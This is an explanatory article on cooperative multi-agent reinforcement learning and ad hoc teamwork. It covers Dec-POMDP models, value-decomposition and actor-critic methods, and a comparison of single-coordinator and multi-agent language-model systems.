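# Training every agent together or one agent among strangers: fully cooperative multi-agent learning and ad hoc teamwork

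## Shared-reward tasks and the question of who controls the agents

Cooperative multi-agent learning is the branch of machine learning that studies how several decision-making programs, called agents, can learn to work as a team. An agent may drive a warehouse robot, steer a car or play a hand in a card game. Researchers have mostly studied two versions of the problem. In fully cooperative learning, one algorithm produces the behaviour of every agent in the team, and the agents share a reward. In ad hoc teamwork, the algorithm produces the behaviour of a single agent, which must work with teammates that other people built and that it cannot change. The task can be the same in both versions.

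Both usually use reinforcement learning, in which an agent improves by trial and error. The agent follows a policy, a rule that picks its next action (or a probability for each action) from what it has seen and done so far. After each step it receives a numerical reward. One complete run of the task is an episode, and the total reward from an episode is the return. Later rewards usually count for less in the return. A reward that arrives after t steps is multiplied by γ^t, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 adds 0.59 to the return if it arrives after five steps and 0.35 after ten. The learning algorithm runs many episodes and shifts the policy towards actions that led to higher returns.

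### A box that takes three robots to lift

*N-Agent Ad Hoc Teamwork* (Wang, Durugkar and colleagues, 2024) describes a warehouse where robots from two companies, A and B, work together, and one job is lifting a box that takes three robots. The standard model for such a job is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state of the world and the agents' actions. "Partially observable" means that each agent may see only part of that state, and "decentralised" means that each agent acts on its own observations. The table applies the model to the box, using invented numbers.

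| Symbol | Element | In the warehouse |
|---|---|---|
| I | The set of agents | The three robots in the team |
| S | The possible states, with a probability for each starting state | Where the robots and the box are, who has a grip, whether the box is up |
| Aᵢ | The actions open to agent i | Drive, grip, lift, lower, wait |
| T | The probability of each next state, given the present state and everyone's actions | If all three grip and lift together, the box rises nine times in ten; with two it never rises |
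| R | The reward to the team, given the state and everyone's actions | 1 when the robots lower the raised box onto the conveyor, otherwise 0 |
| Oᵢ | The observations agent i can receive | Its own side of the box and any robot in front of its camera |
| O | The probability of each set of observations, given the actions and the new state | In poor light a camera misses a nearby robot one time in five |
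| H | The horizon, the number of steps before the episode ends | 50 steps |
| γ | The discount factor | 0.9, so that a quick delivery is worth more |

The reward has no subscript because the whole team shares it, which makes the task cooperative. Each agent has its own observations, and most of the difficulty comes from them. A robot may see a teammate take its grip and then lose sight of it behind the box, so it needs to remember what it saw. A policy in a Dec-POMDP therefore maps an agent's whole history of observations and actions to its next action. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Amato, 2024) points out that policies that react only to the latest observation can be arbitrarily worse. A joint policy is a set of policies, one for each agent, and solving the Dec-POMDP means finding the joint policy with the highest expected return.

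If the robots remember past observations, the number of policies to search becomes enormous. Suppose, in a much smaller task, that each robot has four actions and two possible observations, and the episode lasts three steps. A robot can then face 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 different observation histories, which gives it 4⁷ = 16,384 deterministic policies. Three robots have about 4.4 trillion joint policies, and a fourth step raises the number to more than 10²⁷.

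Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman introduced the Dec-POMDP in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2013 online copy; journal version 2002). They proved that the finite-horizon problem with two or more agents is complete for nondeterministic exponential time. No polynomial-time algorithm can solve it, and an exact method will most likely need doubly exponential time in the worst case. With a single agent that sees the full state, the problem can be solved in polynomial time.

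Their proof turns a tiling puzzle into a team task. The puzzle is to determine whether a given set of tile types can cover a large grid so that all neighbours match. In the team task, each agent is shown a randomly chosen square of the grid and names a tile for it, without knowing the other's square. The team loses a point if the two tiles could not belong to one correct tiling. The agents are safe from loss only if both policies contain the same complete tiling. A designer who writes both policies can ensure this if a correct tiling exists. If two designers work out different correct tilings, each agent would do perfectly with a copy of itself, but the two would lose points together whenever both were shown the same square and their tilings disagreed there.

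### Shared reward and control are separate questions

Whether the agents on a team share a reward is a separate question from whether one algorithm sets all their policies. People often confuse the two because a designer who builds a whole team usually also gives it a common goal.

Agents controlled by one designer may or may not share a reward. The textbook *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer, 2024) gives the example of a hundred robots that one learning system trains to fill warehouse orders. The designer can reward each robot for the orders it completes itself, or give all hundred a shared reward whenever any of them completes one. The rewards can even be opposed, as in chess, where a single algorithm can train both players although one player's win is the other's loss.

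*On Partially Controlled Multi-Agent Systems* (Brafman and Tennenholtz, 1996) considers a case in which the agents do not share a reward and the designer controls only some of them. Its example is also set in a warehouse. One designer programs robots to return every tool to its place and expects other designers to do the same, but a newcomer programs a robot to skip the returns to save time. Brafman and Tennenholtz modelled this as a prisoner's dilemma. Two robots that follow the rule get 2 each, a robot that breaks it against one that follows it gets 10 and leaves the other with −10, and two that break it get −5 each. They proposed having some of the first designer's robots punish offenders, so that robots would no longer benefit from breaking the rule.

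A threat of that kind is of little use when every agent already wants the box on the conveyor. Fully cooperative learning and ad hoc teamwork both assume a shared reward, although *A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research* (Mirsky, Carlucho and colleagues, 2022) also allows teammates to have extra goals of their own, as long as these do not conflict with the common task. The two settings differ in which agents are controlled. An agent is controlled if the algorithm under discussion produces its policy, and uncontrolled, or a stranger, if its policy comes from elsewhere and the algorithm cannot change it.

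The model in the table has no entry for this. Write J(π₁, π₂, π₃) for the expected return when the three robots follow policies π₁, π₂ and π₃. If Company A supplies all three robots, its algorithm looks for

max J(π₁, π₂, π₃) over π₁, π₂ and π₃.

If Company A supplies one robot and Company B the other two, the task is the same Dec-POMDP, but the algorithm can look only for

max J(π₁, π₂, π₃) over π₁, with π₂ and π₃ given.

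A policy that reaches this second maximum is a best response to π₂ and π₃. The second maximum can never exceed the first, because an algorithm that chooses all three policies could choose Company B's π₂ and π₃. The formula also leaves out that Company A's robot usually does not know π₂ and π₃ when it arrives, which is the harder part of the job.

*The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems* (Claus and Boutilier, 1998) describes a small game in which two agents each pick one of two actions, and both receive 10 if the picks match and nothing if they differ. The agents could be two robots that must both take a box by its long sides or both by its short sides. The best action depends on the partner. If the partner goes for the long sides 70% of the time, the long sides earn 7 on average and the short sides 3, so the best response is always to go for the long sides.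 If the partner has the opposite habit, the best response is always to go for the short sides.

Claus and Boutilier also had two learners play this game together repeatedly. The learners soon coordinated, settling on each of the two matching outcomes in about half of the trials. This is harmless if one person controls both agents, because either outcome gives a reward of 10.

### What control does and does not include

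Controlling an agent here means choosing its policy, which doesn't require a live link to the agent while it works. Amato describes the most common arrangement in the field, centralised training for decentralised execution, in which the algorithm can pool any information during training, often in a simulator, and each agent then acts only on its own observations. If Company A trained three robots this way and sent them out with their radios off, it would still control all three. Bernstein and colleagues described the same division as "centralized planning for distributed agents".

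Central command is a stronger assumption. A dispatcher program receives all three camera feeds at every step and sends each robot its next action. Each robot's action can therefore depend on what the other two have seen, which lets the team do things that separate robots cannot. However, the team needs fast and reliable links throughout the episode.

A designer can fully control a team without a central program that computes a joint policy. In independent learning, each robot updates its own policy from its own experience, but these methods still typically assume, as Amato notes, that all the agents learn with the same algorithm and at the same time. The team counts as fully controlled because the designer installed the learning rule that produces every robot's policy.

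Agents can communicate without being under common control. A Dec-POMDP can treat a message as an action for the sender and an observation for the receiver. A Company B robot might broadcast its planned route on a channel that every robot in the building understands. This would help Company A's robot a good deal, but the sender would still be a stranger, because Company A doesn't control what it broadcasts or where it drives next. For agents under common control, messages that are instant, noiseless and carry no penalty remove the problem of separate views. The best plan is then to share every observation, which lets the team act as a single agent.

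The hardest distinction is between control and influence. Suppose Company B's robots lift as soon as they detect two other grips on the box. If one other robot is already gripping the box, Company A's robot can trigger a lift by gripping it too. This changes what its teammate does, but not the rule the teammate follows. Mirsky and colleagues make this distinction and extend it to teammates that learn. Such a teammate may adapt to the newcomer, but someone else determined how it adapts.

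Influence of this kind can be worth some lost reward. *Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams* (Stone, Kaminka and colleagues, 2010) describes a problem in which a teacher and a learner take turns pulling the arms of a slot machine to maximize their combined payoff. The teacher knows the average payoff of each of the three arms and may pull any of them. The learner may pull only the two worse arms, and it always chooses the one with the best average so far. On its own, the teacher would pull the best arm every time. With the learner watching, it may do better to give up some payoff now and pull a worse arm, so that the learner gets a more accurate idea of which of its two arms is better. The teacher can influence the learner only through the results it shows, because it cannot change the learner's greedy rule.

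These distinctions also apply to agents built from large language models. According to Amato, the agents in systems such as AutoGen and MetaGPT share all their information and follow a protocol fixed by a person, which puts them close to central control. ProAgent, by contrast, is a single language-model agent that sends no messages and infers its partner's intentions from the partner's behaviour.

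### Two lines of research and a common scale

Research on the two settings developed largely separately. Claus and Boutilier asked whether reinforcement learners with a common interest would settle on a coordinated outcome, and whether that outcome would be the best one. Bernstein and colleagues gave a general model and showed how hard it is to solve exactly. In both papers, whoever poses the problem controls the whole team. Much of the later work on fully cooperative learning keeps that assumption and focuses on making the search for a solution feasible with more agents and longer tasks.

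The other line of research began with doubts about that assumption. Bowling and McCracken (2005), in *Coordination and Adaptation in Impromptu Teams*, observed that existing teamwork techniques relied on the members having been "developed together as a whole". They studied a single agent joining an unknown team in simulated robot soccer, where the existing players had their own skills and ways of coordinating. Five years later Stone and colleagues posed the problem as a challenge to the field and called such teams ad hoc teams. Robot soccer squads could agree on their roles before a match because one group had programmed every player, but Stone and colleagues expected robots and software to stay in service so long that new agents would have to work with old ones that nobody could easily change. They saw earlier work on cooperative learning, including Claus and Boutilier's, as a possible starting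 point. By 2022 Mirsky and colleagues had found 464 papers containing the phrase "ad hoc teamwork".

Wang and colleagues describe both problems using two numbers: M, the number of agents in the team, and N, the number that the algorithm controls. In the box example, M is 3. If all three robots run policies from Company A's algorithm, then N = M and the problem is fully cooperative learning. If only one does and the other two come from Company B, then N = 1 and the problem is ad hoc teamwork. A robot counts toward N only if the algorithm sets its policy, so an old Company A robot whose software nobody can update any more does not count. When N = 2, two robots can prepare together to work with a third that neither has met, and the algorithm looks for the policies with the highest expected return over the mix of teams that may form.

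## Controlling every agent

When Company A supplies all three robots, its algorithm can search over all three policies at once for the highest expected return. Besides a shared reward, this objective assumes that the designer chooses every teammate's policy and that the robots trained together are also deployed together. It also assumes that during training the algorithm may pool what all the robots have seen and done, along with any other information the simulator can provide.

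This lets the designer decide in advance much of what the robots would otherwise have to work out at the box. Training can assign robot 1 to the left side, robot 2 to the right and robot 3 to the back, so the robots don't have to negotiate their positions.

A designer who controls every agent can also break ties between equally good plans. Suppose two robots can grip a box by its long sides or its short sides, but fail if they choose differently. Amato points out that separate value estimates can't settle the choice, because each robot's estimates are the same for both grips. The designer can pick one grip at random and write it into both policies.

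The robots can also rely on each other's habits. If robot 2 always pauses for one step before lifting, robot 1 can learn to pause too, without looking. Every Dec-POMDP has a deterministic optimal joint policy, so the designer can make the robots this predictable to each other without reducing the reward they can achieve. But if robot 1 is paired with a new partner that doesn't pause, the lift could fail.

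### One reward, several learners

Controlling every agent still leaves many difficulties. *A Survey of Progress on Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Open Environment* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) lists four: agents see only part of the state, the search space grows exponentially with the number of agents, one shared reward has to guide every agent, and all the agents change at the same time as they learn.

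Suppose robots 1 and 2 lift while robot 3 waits. The box stays on the floor and the whole team gets a reward of 0, which doesn't show whose action was wrong. An algorithm that makes every action in a low-reward episode less likely will discourage the two correct lifts as well as robot 3's mistake. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem.

The other problem is that agents learning at the same time keep changing what each of them has to learn. A robot that learns on its own treats its teammates as part of the environment. This would be an ordinary single-agent problem if the teammates' policies were fixed, but they are learning too, so an action that failed a thousand episodes ago may now be the right one, and the robot's old experience is no longer a reliable guide. *A Comprehensive Survey of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Buşoniu, Babuška and De Schutter, 2008) notes that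 most single-agent methods lose their convergence guarantees as a result.

Claus and Boutilier devised a small example, the climbing game, in which learning goes wrong for this reason. Two agents each pick one of three actions, and both receive the payoff shown in the table. The table follows the layout in *Pareto Actor-Critic for Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022).

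| | Agent 2 plays A | Agent 2 plays B | Agent 2 plays C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 plays A | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| Agent 1 plays B | −30 | 7 | 0 |
| Agent 1 plays C | 0 | 6 | 5 |

The best outcome is 11. If both agents start by choosing at random, agent 1 averages −6.3 from A, −7.7 from B and 3.7 from C, while agent 2 averages −6.3, −5.7 and 1.7. Both drift towards C, where they get 5. While agent 1 keeps choosing C, agent 2 discovers that B gives 6 and switches. Agent 1 then does better by switching to B as well, and they end up with 7.

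The agents stay there because one that tries A alone gets −30. When agent 2 plays only A and B, A is agent 1's best choice only if agent 2 plays it more than about 77% of the time. The learners in Claus and Boutilier's runs took this route and stopped at a payoff of 7.

Claus and Boutilier also studied learners that see their partner's actions and keep a separate value for every pair of actions. These learners performed much like the ones that ignored their partners. Such a learner can learn that the reward is 11 when both agents choose A, but it chooses its own action by averaging these values by how often its partner has taken each action, and A's average is very low.

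A designer who sets the learning rule for both agents can avoid this problem. In distributed Q-learning, which Amato describes, each agent values an action at the best result it has ever produced and ignores anything worse. Agent 1's values become 11, 7 and 6, and agent 2's become 11, 7 and 5, so both choose A. The reasoning is that bad results during training mostly come from a partner that is still exploring or playing badly. The method fails when rewards are random, because a single lucky draw permanently inflates an action's value. Hysteretic Q-learning, a less extreme version, also learns from disappointing results, but more slowly than from good ones. Both methods depend on the partner using the same rule. If the partner kept playing B, an optimistic agent that kept playing A would receive −30 every round.

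### Training together, acting apart

Training a central dispatcher and then splitting its policy among the robots seldom works, because the dispatcher's order to robot 1 can depend on what robot 3 sees, and robot 1 lacks that information when it acts alone. Centralised training for decentralised execution therefore gives each robot its own policy from the start and uses the pooled information only to train those policies.

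The simplest widely used method is independent proximal policy optimisation, or IPPO. Each agent has an actor, which is its policy, and a critic, which estimates V(hᵢ), the return to expect after history hᵢ. After each step the algorithm computes the advantage, which measures how much better things went than the critic predicted:

Âᵢ = r + γV(hᵢ′) − V(hᵢ).

Here r is the shared reward and hᵢ′ is the agent's history after the step. A positive advantage makes the action more likely in future and a negative one makes it less likely. To stop a few lucky episodes from changing the policy too much, the algorithm takes the ratio ρᵢ between the action's new and old probabilities and maximises

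min(ρᵢÂᵢ, clip(ρᵢ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)Âᵢ),

where "clip" holds the ratio between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. Suppose ε is 0.2 and the old policy chose a good action 30% of the time. Raising that to 36% improves the objective, and raising it further in the same round adds nothing.

IPPO usually uses parameter sharing, which means that all the robots use one neural network. The network trains on every robot's experience, and training scales better to large teams. The robots can still behave differently because each feeds in its own history, and the designer can add the robot's number as an extra input so that the network learns separate roles. Amato classifies IPPO as a centralised method because the robots share a network during training, even though its critic takes one agent's history at a time as input.

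Multi-agent PPO, or MAPPO, keeps the same rule for the actor but gives the critic the whole team's histories. Suppose robot 1 lifts and the box doesn't move because robot 3, hidden behind the box, never gripped it. A critic that reads only robot 1's history predicts a high reward, so the lift gets a negative mark. A central critic also reads robot 3's history and predicts a low reward, so the mark is close to zero. After training, the designer discards the critic, and each robot keeps only its actor.

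The advantage of a central critic is smaller than this example suggests. Robot 1 can't act on what it doesn't see, so over many episodes the two critics push its policy in the same direction on average. According to Amato, a central critic handles changing teammates better, but it makes individual updates noisier and is harder to train with many agents. It also doesn't solve the problem in the climbing game. *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports 50 runs with each type of critic, and both methods converged on C with C, worth 5. As long as the partner rarely plays A, the updates for A mostly reflect payoffs of −30 and 0.

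Some central critics read the simulator's true state but not the agents' histories, and this extra information can harm learning. In Amato's counterexample, two agents face two doors, one of which hides a tiger. The agents can listen for noisy hints or open a door. A critic that reads only the state has one value for "tiger left" and one for "tiger right", and neither rises after ten matching hints in a row. Listening therefore seems to have no benefit, and the agents learn to open a door without listening first. A critic that reads both the state and the histories avoids this error and often performs best.

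A central critic can also deal directly with credit assignment. Counterfactual multi-agent policy gradients, or COMA, gives each agent its own advantage:

Aᵢ = Q(h, a) − Σ πᵢ(a′|hᵢ) Q(h, a′, a₋ᵢ), summed over agent i's possible actions a′.

Q(h, a) is the expected return when the team has joint history h and takes joint action a, and a₋ᵢ stands for the actions of everyone except agent i. The formula compares the expected return of the joint action the team took with the average over the actions agent i might have taken, with its teammates' actions held fixed. In the failed lift, if the expected return is 0.9 when all three robots lift and 0 otherwise, and robot 3 lifts half the time, then robot 3's average is 0.45 and its wait gets an advantage of −0.45. Robot 1's average is 0, because no action of its own could have helped while robot 3 waited, so its lift gets an advantage of 0. COMA was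 influential, but newer methods tend to outperform it and few people use it now.

### Splitting the team's value among its members

Other methods have no separate actor and choose actions directly from Q-values. This is hard because the number of joint actions grows quickly with the number of agents. Three robots with five actions each have 125 joint actions at every step, and ten robots have nearly ten million. Even with a complete table of values, a robot acting alone couldn't look up the best joint action because it doesn't know its teammates' histories.

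Value decomposition networks, or VDN, avoid both problems by treating the team's value as a sum:

Q(h, a) ≈ Q₁(h₁, a₁) + Q₂(h₂, a₂) + Q₃(h₃, a₃).

Training adjusts all three terms together to move their sum toward r + γ Σ max Qᵢ(hᵢ′, aᵢ′), the reward plus the discounted value of the best next actions. No one has to divide the reward among the robots by hand. The sum is highest when each term is highest, so after training each robot can maximise its own Qᵢ. The three robots then compare 15 numbers in total, instead of the 125 that a joint search would require.

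A sum can describe only tasks in which each action adds a fixed amount whatever the other agents do. If all nine action pairs count equally, the sum that best fits the climbing game's payoff table gives 8.8 when both agents play C and −9.2 when both play A. The true payoffs are 5 and 11, so agents that relied on this sum would choose C even though A is better.

QMIX replaces the sum with a more flexible function f, which a small "mixing" network learns:

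Q(h, a) ≈ f(Q₁, Q₂, Q₃; s), with ∂f/∂Qᵢ ≥ 0 for every agent i.

The state s helps set the mixing network's weights, none of which are negative. The condition on the right makes f monotonic, so the team's value never goes down when one agent's value goes up. If each robot picks its highest-valued action, the team therefore gets the highest value of f, as with the sum. After training, the designer discards the mixing network.

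Still, no monotonic f can represent the climbing game's payoffs. When agent 2 plays A, agent 1 does better with A than with B (11 against −30), so Q₁(A) would have to be larger than Q₁(B). When agent 2 plays B, agent 1 does better with B than with A (7 against −30), so Q₁(B) would have to be larger than Q₁(A). Both can't be true. The same problem arises whenever the better of two actions depends on what a teammate does at the same moment, for example when robots have to lift a box that tips over if only two of them lift.

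Later methods loosen the restriction. Weighted QMIX gives the most promising joint actions more weight in training, so that the errors fall mostly on actions the team won't take. QPLEX can in principle represent any table in which the best joint action combines each agent's highest-valued action, including the climbing game's. Learning may still fail to find the best outcome, even when a method can represent it. *QSIM* (2026) tests value-based methods on a rearranged climbing game and notes that many algorithms still get stuck at safer outcomes.

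### The methods in 2025 and 2026

Scores from before 2025 are mostly of historical interest. Many came from the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, in which agents control the units in a video-game battle. The original version was deterministic and hid little from the agents, so it hardly tested the memory and guesswork that a Dec-POMDP requires. In a 2022 review cited by Amato, Gorsane and colleagues examined 75 papers on cooperative learning. Most used a single environment, a third gave no measure of uncertainty, and published results for the same algorithm on the same StarCraft maps differed substantially.

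Researchers still use these methods regularly. In the September 2026 edition of his text, Amato calls MAPPO the most widely used method with a central critic and QPLEX one of the best performers among methods that train centrally, while VDN serves mainly as a baseline. *Multi-Agent Craftax* (2025), a benchmark for open-ended tasks, uses MAPPO, IPPO and a Q-learning method with VDN's sum.

Recent comparisons of MAPPO and IPPO have no consistent winner. In the battle simulator *TABX* (2026), both performed well in most scenarios, with IPPO ahead in three. QMIX outperformed independent Q-learning in several. *CoRe-MARL* (2026) trained MAPPO and IPPO on a task in which a network of centres redistributes resources to serve people evenly. Over the last 100 of 30,000 training episodes, MAPPO averaged −5.68 and IPPO −17.81 (closer to zero is better), and in the final evaluation MAPPO gave the worst-served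 centre 31% more service than IPPO did. A central critic evidently helps in some tasks and not in others, much as theory suggests.

Researchers have also begun to train teams of language models this way. In 2026 work that Amato describes, each agent's observation is its prompt, its action is a complete reply, and all the agents share a reward. A central critic performed about as well as separate critics on short tasks with frequent rewards, and considerably better on long tasks with rare rewards. Amato knows of no method that learns from experience alone and is guaranteed to find the best joint policy in a Dec-POMDP.

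### One agent for everyone or one agent each

A dispatcher can copy anything that separate robots would do, so the best central policy is never worse than the best set of separate policies. Real systems rarely have the best policy of either kind. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested both arrangements with agents built on existing language models. In one, a single coordinator received every user's request. In the other, each user had a separate agent, and the agents could message each other. The study covered 77 scenarios in four environments and used up to five models, normally with 20 episodes for each scenario and arrangement. The table gives the results for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5, in that order.

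| Environment | Measure | Coordinator | Team with messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 to 16 researchers share a budget of AI tokens | Value of finished jobs, as a share of the best possible | 64%, 32% | 30%, 12% |
| 4 programmers need code merged before a deadline | Value merged, as a share of the best feasible | 92%, 93% | 81%, 78% |
| Urgent patients call a fully booked clinic | Patient booked in time and the displaced patient rebooked | 84.3%, 74.2% | 70.5%, 65.3% |
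| 4 to 16 people share a food order or a booking | One user's particular request honoured | About twice as often as the team | Lower for every model |

Teams that couldn't exchange messages did even worse with the token budget, at 7% and 2%. In the clinic, where agents could read shared patient notes, the lack of messages hurt performance little, and the Opus 5 team did better without them.

Each user had a separate goal, with "no built-in shared goal". In one of the token scenarios, the jobs needed 288 million tokens and the budget was 100 million, so finishing one researcher's work meant dropping another's. The score measured the result for the group, but the agents didn't know the values it was based on, so an agent could serve its own user well and still lower the score. The experiment therefore changed both the number of agents making decisions and the interests each one served, and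 it can't show whether one controller does better when everyone shares a reward. Paliskara and colleagues cite earlier work on agents with a common goal, in which extra agents raise scores on some benchmarks but a single agent often matches a team of copies.

Some of these failures would probably also trouble a team with a shared reward. As the token teams grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever did anything fell from 66% to 10%, which suggests that no agent took charge. In the clinic, GPT-5.6-terra's team nearly matched its coordinator when each patient gave all the facts in one call (89.6% against 89.9%), but fell far behind when the facts arrived over several calls (44.9% against 70.2%). With the shared orders and bookings, the agent that made the final commitment had almost always been sent the crucial request, but the message had entered its context in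 time in only 47% to 67% of episodes. Yet for more than half of the patients with scattered facts that the Opus 5 team failed, the agent handling the case had every fact it needed and still didn't make the booking.

The teams did much better once the researchers gave all the agents the same instructions. In the clinic, rules about booking urgent patients and acting on second-hand information raised the two Claude teams to 95.3% and 91.8%, well above the ordinary coordinators. In the code-merging task, both teams reached 97% when every agent knew the order of priorities and a lead agent announced which change to drop. Opus 5 did about as well without the lead. These comparisons favor the teams, because the coordinators had no such help. Even so, the teams recovered most of the loss without handing every decision to one agent, because someone could give them all the same rules. Paliskara and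 colleagues warn that agents in a shared workspace can't count on having either a lead or common guidance.

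## Controlling one agent among unfamiliar teammates

When Company B supplies two of the three robots at the box, Company A can prepare only its own robot, so it can no longer assign the sides or write matching habits into all three policies. In 2010, Stone and colleagues set the challenge of building an agent that can "efficiently and robustly collaborate with previously unknown teammates" on tasks to which every team member can contribute. They stressed that the goal is to build and evaluate a single agent, even if the task needs a team.

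### Two candidates for one place

A team's score reveals little about a newcomer, because a strong team may do well despite a weak member. Stone and colleagues therefore proposed comparing two candidates in the same place on the same team. Their procedure needs a range of tasks and a pool of possible teammates, and each round goes as follows:

1. Draw a task at random.
2. Draw from the pool a team of two or more agents whose expected score on the task reaches a fixed minimum.
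3. Remove one member at random.
4. Put each candidate in the empty place in turn, run the task, and add the team's score to that candidate's total.

After many rounds, the candidate with the higher total is the better ad hoc teammate for that pool and those tasks.

The minimum keeps out teams that couldn't have done the job. An agent qualifies for the pool if some team that includes it can reach the minimum, so it doesn't have to achieve anything alone, and a robot that can lift only one side of a box is good enough. Because the procedure removes a member at random, a candidate may have to fill any role. In a pick-up game of robot soccer, it might have to notice that the team has no goalkeeper and go in goal, or go to the ball more often if the other players are weak.

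The candidates may know the pool in advance, but not which of its members they will meet. The pool can be infinite, in which case knowing it means knowing limits on the teammates, for example that none moves faster than two metres per second.

Which candidate wins depends on the pool of teammates. Suppose candidate X succeeds in 90% of lifts with quick teammates and 10% with slow ones, while candidate Y succeeds in 60% with either. If four in five teams are quick, X averages 74% and wins. If half are slow, X drops to 50% and Y wins. A claim that an agent is good at ad hoc teamwork therefore means little without knowing who its teammates were.

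### Three assumptions and where they blur

Mirsky and colleagues characterise the problem by three assumptions: no prior coordination, no control over teammates, and a common objective.

No prior coordination means nobody can assign roles beforehand or train the whole team together. The newcomer may still know something about its teammates, perhaps from an expert who has worked with them, and the teammates may know each other well. A borderline case is an agent that has already practised with every team it could meet and only has to find out which one it has joined. Ribeiro, Oren and colleagues (2025) study such agents in *RecBayes* and count the problem as ad hoc teamwork, because the agent must recognise the team on the spot and can't agree on anything with it first. They treat cooperation with new teams as a separate problem.

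The newcomer has no control over its teammates, so it can't change their policies, their communication protocols or the way they learn. It can act in the environment but can't change the environment's properties. For example, it may pick up a box but not change how much everyone can see. An experiment by Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, comes close to breaking the rule against controlling teammates. Two agents cook soup together, and the controlled agent has an extra action that sets which of two jobs its partner works on. The partner still does the job at its own speed and by its own fixed policy. But Mirsky and colleagues write that a newcomer may give its teammates incentives but can't dictate their behaviour, and by that standard the extra action arguably gives the agent too much power over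 its partner.

Teammates who share an objective can also have private ones. A footballer whose contract pays a bonus for goals may dribble when a pass looks better, and still want the team to win. *Learning When to Cooperate Under Heterogeneous Goals* (Taylor-Davies, Bramley and Lucas, 2026) tests what happens when agents may have no common objective. In one of its tasks, two agents move around a grid whose corners give a reward only if both agents go to the same one. A corner can be worth 1 to one agent and nothing to the other. Either agent can also go to the centre alone for 0.2. If some corner is worth 1 to both, they should meet there. Otherwise they have no common objective, and the controlled agent should take the 0.2 instead of waiting for a partner that has no reason to come. The usual definition of ad hoc teamwork excludes such an episode, but an agent among strangers may not know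 at the start that it is in one.

### Teammates as part of the environment

The formula for a best response took π₂ and π₃ as given. A designer who doesn't know which teammates will turn up can instead aim for the highest average over the ones that might. Gu, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Online Ad Hoc Teamwork under Partial Observability*, add a set of possible teammate policies, Γ, to the Dec-POMDP. For the three robots, the objective becomes

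max E[J(π₁, π₂, π₃)] over π₁, with π₂ and π₃ drawn from Γ.

The policy with the best average return across teammates need not be a best response to any of them. Suppose each match in the grip game earns 10, an episode has ten lifts, and rewards are not discounted. Half of all partners always grip the long sides, and the other half always grip the short sides. An agent that ignores its partner earns 50 on average. An agent that guesses on the first lift and then copies its partner's previous grip averages 95. No policy has a higher average across both kinds of partner, but a best response to a known partner would earn 100.

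This copying policy is an ordinary policy for one agent, which suggests an objection: ad hoc teamwork may be single-agent reinforcement learning under another name. Jing, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork*, write out the step that supports it. If the teammates' policies are fixed, robot 1 can treat them as part of the environment, with new transition probabilities

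T′(s′ | s, a₁) = Σ π₂(a₂ | o₂) π₃(a₃ | o₃) T(s′ | s, a₁, a₂, a₃), summed over a₂ and a₃.

Suppose the box rises nine times in ten when all three robots lift, and at this moment robot 2 lifts with probability 0.8 and robot 3 with probability 0.5. For robot 1, lifting then raises the box with probability 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.36. If robot 1 is unsure who its teammates are, their identity becomes a hidden part of the state that stays the same throughout the episode. With fixed teammates and a known distribution over them, robot 1 therefore faces a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), which is a Dec-POMDP with one agent.

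Controlling one agent is easier in theory than controlling a whole team. Bernstein and colleagues proved that finite-horizon planning for two or more agents with separate views is complete for nondeterministic exponential time (NEXP-complete). The single-agent version, a POMDP, is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. Exact methods for it take exponential time in the worst case, rather than doubly exponential. Both completeness results assume that the horizon is shorter than the number of states and that each transition probability and reward takes a constant number of bits. A lone agent can condense everything it has seen into one probability distribution over states and plan from that, but agents with separate views can't all plan from the same distribution.

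The comparison has limits. With an infinite horizon, finding an exactly optimal solution is undecidable for both models, although *Policy Iteration for Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2014) gives a method for finding a Dec-POMDP solution as close to optimal as desired in finite time. *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (2011) shows that the complexity of team problems falls to NP-complete when the agents' observations together reveal the full state and no agent's actions affect what another agent observes or how that other agent's part of the world changes. Robots that each sweep their own aisle might meet these conditions. Treating teammates as part of the environment can also make the single agent's problem much larger. If robot 2 acts on everything it has seen so far, the new state must include robot 2's history, and the number of possible histories grows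 exponentially with the length of the episode.

A more serious problem is that the reduction assumes a known distribution of teammates. Company A has neither Company B's policies nor data on how often it will meet each one, so it has to train with teammates it chose itself. A policy that is optimal with those teammates may fail with Company B's. Single-agent learners also meet environments that differ from their simulators, but in the grip game, the action that was best in training becomes worthless with a partner who has the opposite habit, even though the box is the same.

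The newcomer also has little time. In one of the small foraging tasks that Ribeiro and colleagues use, the original teams finish in about nine steps. The newcomer can't run thousands of practice episodes with them, so it has to work out who they are in the first few steps, while already doing the task.

Teammates may also adapt to the newcomer, and then T′ changes as they learn. If Company A knew their learning rule, it could add their memory to the state and have a POMDP again, though a larger one. Without that rule, it can't write down the model. Jing and colleagues keep every teammate fixed to avoid this difficulty. The objection is therefore right about the form of the problem and the kind of solution to look for, which is a policy that learns about its teammates while working with them. But a designer would still lack the model needed to calculate that policy.

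### Inferring a teammate's type

Stone and colleagues suggested thinking of an ad hoc agent as a toolbox, with one tool for each class of teammate and a way to recognise the class. Much of the later work follows this plan and represents each class by a type, which is a hypothesis about how a teammate chooses its actions. Types can come from hand-written programs, data on earlier teammates or agents trained for the purpose.

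The usual way to recognise a type is Bayes' rule:

P(type | actions) = P(actions | type) × P(type) / P(actions).

The agent starts with a probability for each type. After each action it sees, it multiplies each type's probability by the chance that this type would have taken that action, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1.

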